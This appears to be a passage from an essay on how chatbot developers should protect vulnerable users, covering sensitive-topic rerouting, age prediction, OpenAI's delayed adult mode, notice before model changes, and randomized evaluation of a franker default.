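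False alarms will also fall unevenly, mostly on people who write about grief, illness or loneliness. A widow who talks about her husband every night might be rerouted repeatedly, while someone who only asks for recipes never is. If false alarms were random, someone who chats once a day would have a 45% chance of at least one in a month, but this figure understates the burden on the people most affected. A developer should stop rerouting someone who has repeatedly switched back and shows no new sign of danger.

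Silent routing has one real advantage: it avoids a visible switch, which a person in distress may take as a rejection. A brief, kindly worded notice can largely prevent that reaction. Silence is defensible for a few minutes in an emergency if telling the person would probably make things worse, but there is little reason to make it a standing policy for sensitive topics.

### Treating adults as adults

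Developers can also avoid restricting everybody by finding out who needs more protection. OpenAI has tried to do this by age. In August 2025, Altman wrote that the company would generally treat adults like adults. PurePC's *Nowa polityka OpenAI. ChatGPT będzie mógł generować treści erotyczne* quotes his admission that OpenAI's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". In October, he applied the principle in a plan to allow verified adults more freedom, including erotica, once the company could check ages more fully in December.

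OpenAI did not make the change in December. That month Simo gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new date, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age*. In March OpenAI postponed the adult mode indefinitely. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said other work mattered to more users, though the company still believed in the principle. Telepolis' *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona* reports that OpenAI's advisory council had warned in January that the mode could strengthen unhealthy attachments or reach minors. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and the restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

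OpenAI has introduced the protections for minors. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and launched a separate teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users enter this version automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that the teen version uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Adults have gained control over tone, but OpenAI has so far not given them the greater freedom with mature content that these restrictions were supposed to make possible.

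Anthropic has a simpler policy. It requires all Claude.ai users to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. This means it doesn't have to design a chatbot for children, but a 15-year-old who lies about his age gets the adult version.

OpenAI's system estimates age from signals such as the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. Telepolis reports that at one point it misclassified about 12% of people, which could have let millions of minors into the adult mode. When an estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teen protections, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*. OpenAI has chosen to restrict more adults by mistake to miss fewer children. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users, each percentage point of error would put 7 million of them in the teen version.

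That choice makes sense as long as adults can easily correct the mistake, because a misjudged adult has a reason to speak up and a teenager in the adult version doesn't. At launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* promised that misjudged adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. By November 2026, the promise had exceptions. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that people moved out of the adult version by a new prediction get an email and can verify their age at any time. Whether others can verify depends on their account, and for a while the mobile apps showed the option to some people who could not use it.

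Another drawback of age verification is that users must send a selfie, an identity document or both to an outside company, Persona, which deletes them within seven days. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it feels private may prefer to put up with the teen version.

In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the journalist Mike Elgan (2026) argues that OpenAI has shown it can switch off harmful features, and that it leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. This overlooks the reason for treating adults differently, which is that they have a stronger claim to decide for themselves. But Elgan has a point about what OpenAI could offer. The bus driver might like a chatbot that never hints at having feelings for him, and offering him that option wouldn't interfere with anyone.

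Age is also only a rough guide to how vulnerable a user is to flattery. Plenty of teenagers can handle flattery, and many of the people it has hurt most were adults. Separating users by age lets a developer be stricter with children without being stricter with everyone, but it doesn't identify the adults who are losing touch with reality.

### Notice and a way back

Whatever means a developer picks, it should tell people beforehand, give the real reason and let them undo the change where possible. Notice matters most for retirement, which they can't undo. Subscribers had 15 days to prepare for losing GPT-4o. OpenAI has since been more careful in phasing out custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that organisations build. According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for October 2026, it first stopped most Enterprise customers from creating new ones, let existing ones keep working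 until a set date, and provided instructions for moving them to a replacement.

Notice also gives the developer time to change its mind. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced lower usage allowances for its $200 plan and emailed affected subscribers. A month later it cancelled the reduction, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and people who still had the higher allowance kept it. When OpenAI decided to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, users had already lost the model.

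A developer can't always wait. If a new version is encouraging people to stop taking their medication, the developer should withdraw it that day and explain afterwards. This exception is only for new and serious dangers, so it doesn't cover a model that has been on sale for a year and that the company has merely come to dislike.

The reason developers give should be specific enough for users to dispute. If the café owner is told that "this model often misses basic errors in budgets", she can look for errors in her own, but "we care about your wellbeing" gives her nothing to check. An option to go back should restore what people had before. In August 2025, GPT-5's four optional personalities didn't do this for people who missed GPT-4o, because none of them sounded like it.

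Protections need a way to correct mistakes in both directions, whether they were wrongly applied or wrongly removed. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes a route back for teenagers whom the system has wrongly moved to the adult version, but only the teenager can use it. A parent who notices the mistake has to persuade the teenager to correct it, and the teenager may prefer the adult version.

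### Finding out whether it worked

A developer also needs to check whether the change helped users. Users will rate flattery highly on the day, so the developer has to ask them later. It also needs a comparison group, because people's lives change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Companies often release features in stages, which could provide such a group at no extra cost, but only if they choose at random who gets the feature first. OpenAI gave GPT-6 to paying users on 7 October 2026 and began extending it to everyone else the next day, so comparing those two groups would mostly show how subscribers differ from other people.

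Missing answers can reverse the result. Suppose that 10,000 people get a franker model and 10,000 keep the old one. A month later, 6,000 people in the first group rate the advice they received, giving it an average of 4.2 out of 5, while 8,000 in the second group give an average of 4.0. The franker model appears better. But if everyone who didn't respond would have given a 3, the averages for the full groups would be 3.72 for the franker model and 3.80 for the old one. The developer should therefore try to reach the people who didn't respond, including those who have stopped using the model, and report how low the missing ratings would have to be to overturn its conclusion.

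It should also decide in advance what result would make it reverse the change, since a company that has already announced an improvement will be tempted to find one. For a default that is franker about quarrels, a plan might look like this:

- On 1 March, announce that from 1 April the chatbot will point out when it has heard only one side of a quarrel, and explain why.
- Offer a setting that restores the old behaviour, and mention it the first time the chatbot pushes back.
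- Ask for volunteers, and keep a random half of them on the old default for three months.
- A month after each conversation about a quarrel, ask the volunteers what they did and whether they are glad of the advice.
- Restore the old default unless the franker group's average rating is at least 0.1 points higher, after allowing for missing answers.
- Publish the result either way.

With 10,000 answers from each group and ratings that typically vary by about a point, chance would rarely produce a difference larger than 0.03, so 0.1 is a fair test. A difference of 0.1 is also small, so a developer that can't achieve it has annoyed its users without giving them a benefit they can notice.

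The developer shouldn't be the only one checking the result. In October 2026, seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens came out, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested it and called it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the product failed in five key areas. OpenAI had designed this version to protect its users, so designing a product to be protective doesn't guarantee that it will be safe.

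Leaving half the volunteers on the old default is fair when the evidence suggests small effects, as it does for advice about quarrels, but it would be wrong when the developer believes the old model is feeding people's delusions. In that case, the developer has to make the change first and then have clinicians outside the company review a sample of conversations from before and after, including some that the detector flagged by mistake. It can still set a condition for reversing the change, such as the reviewers finding no fewer dangerous replies than before.
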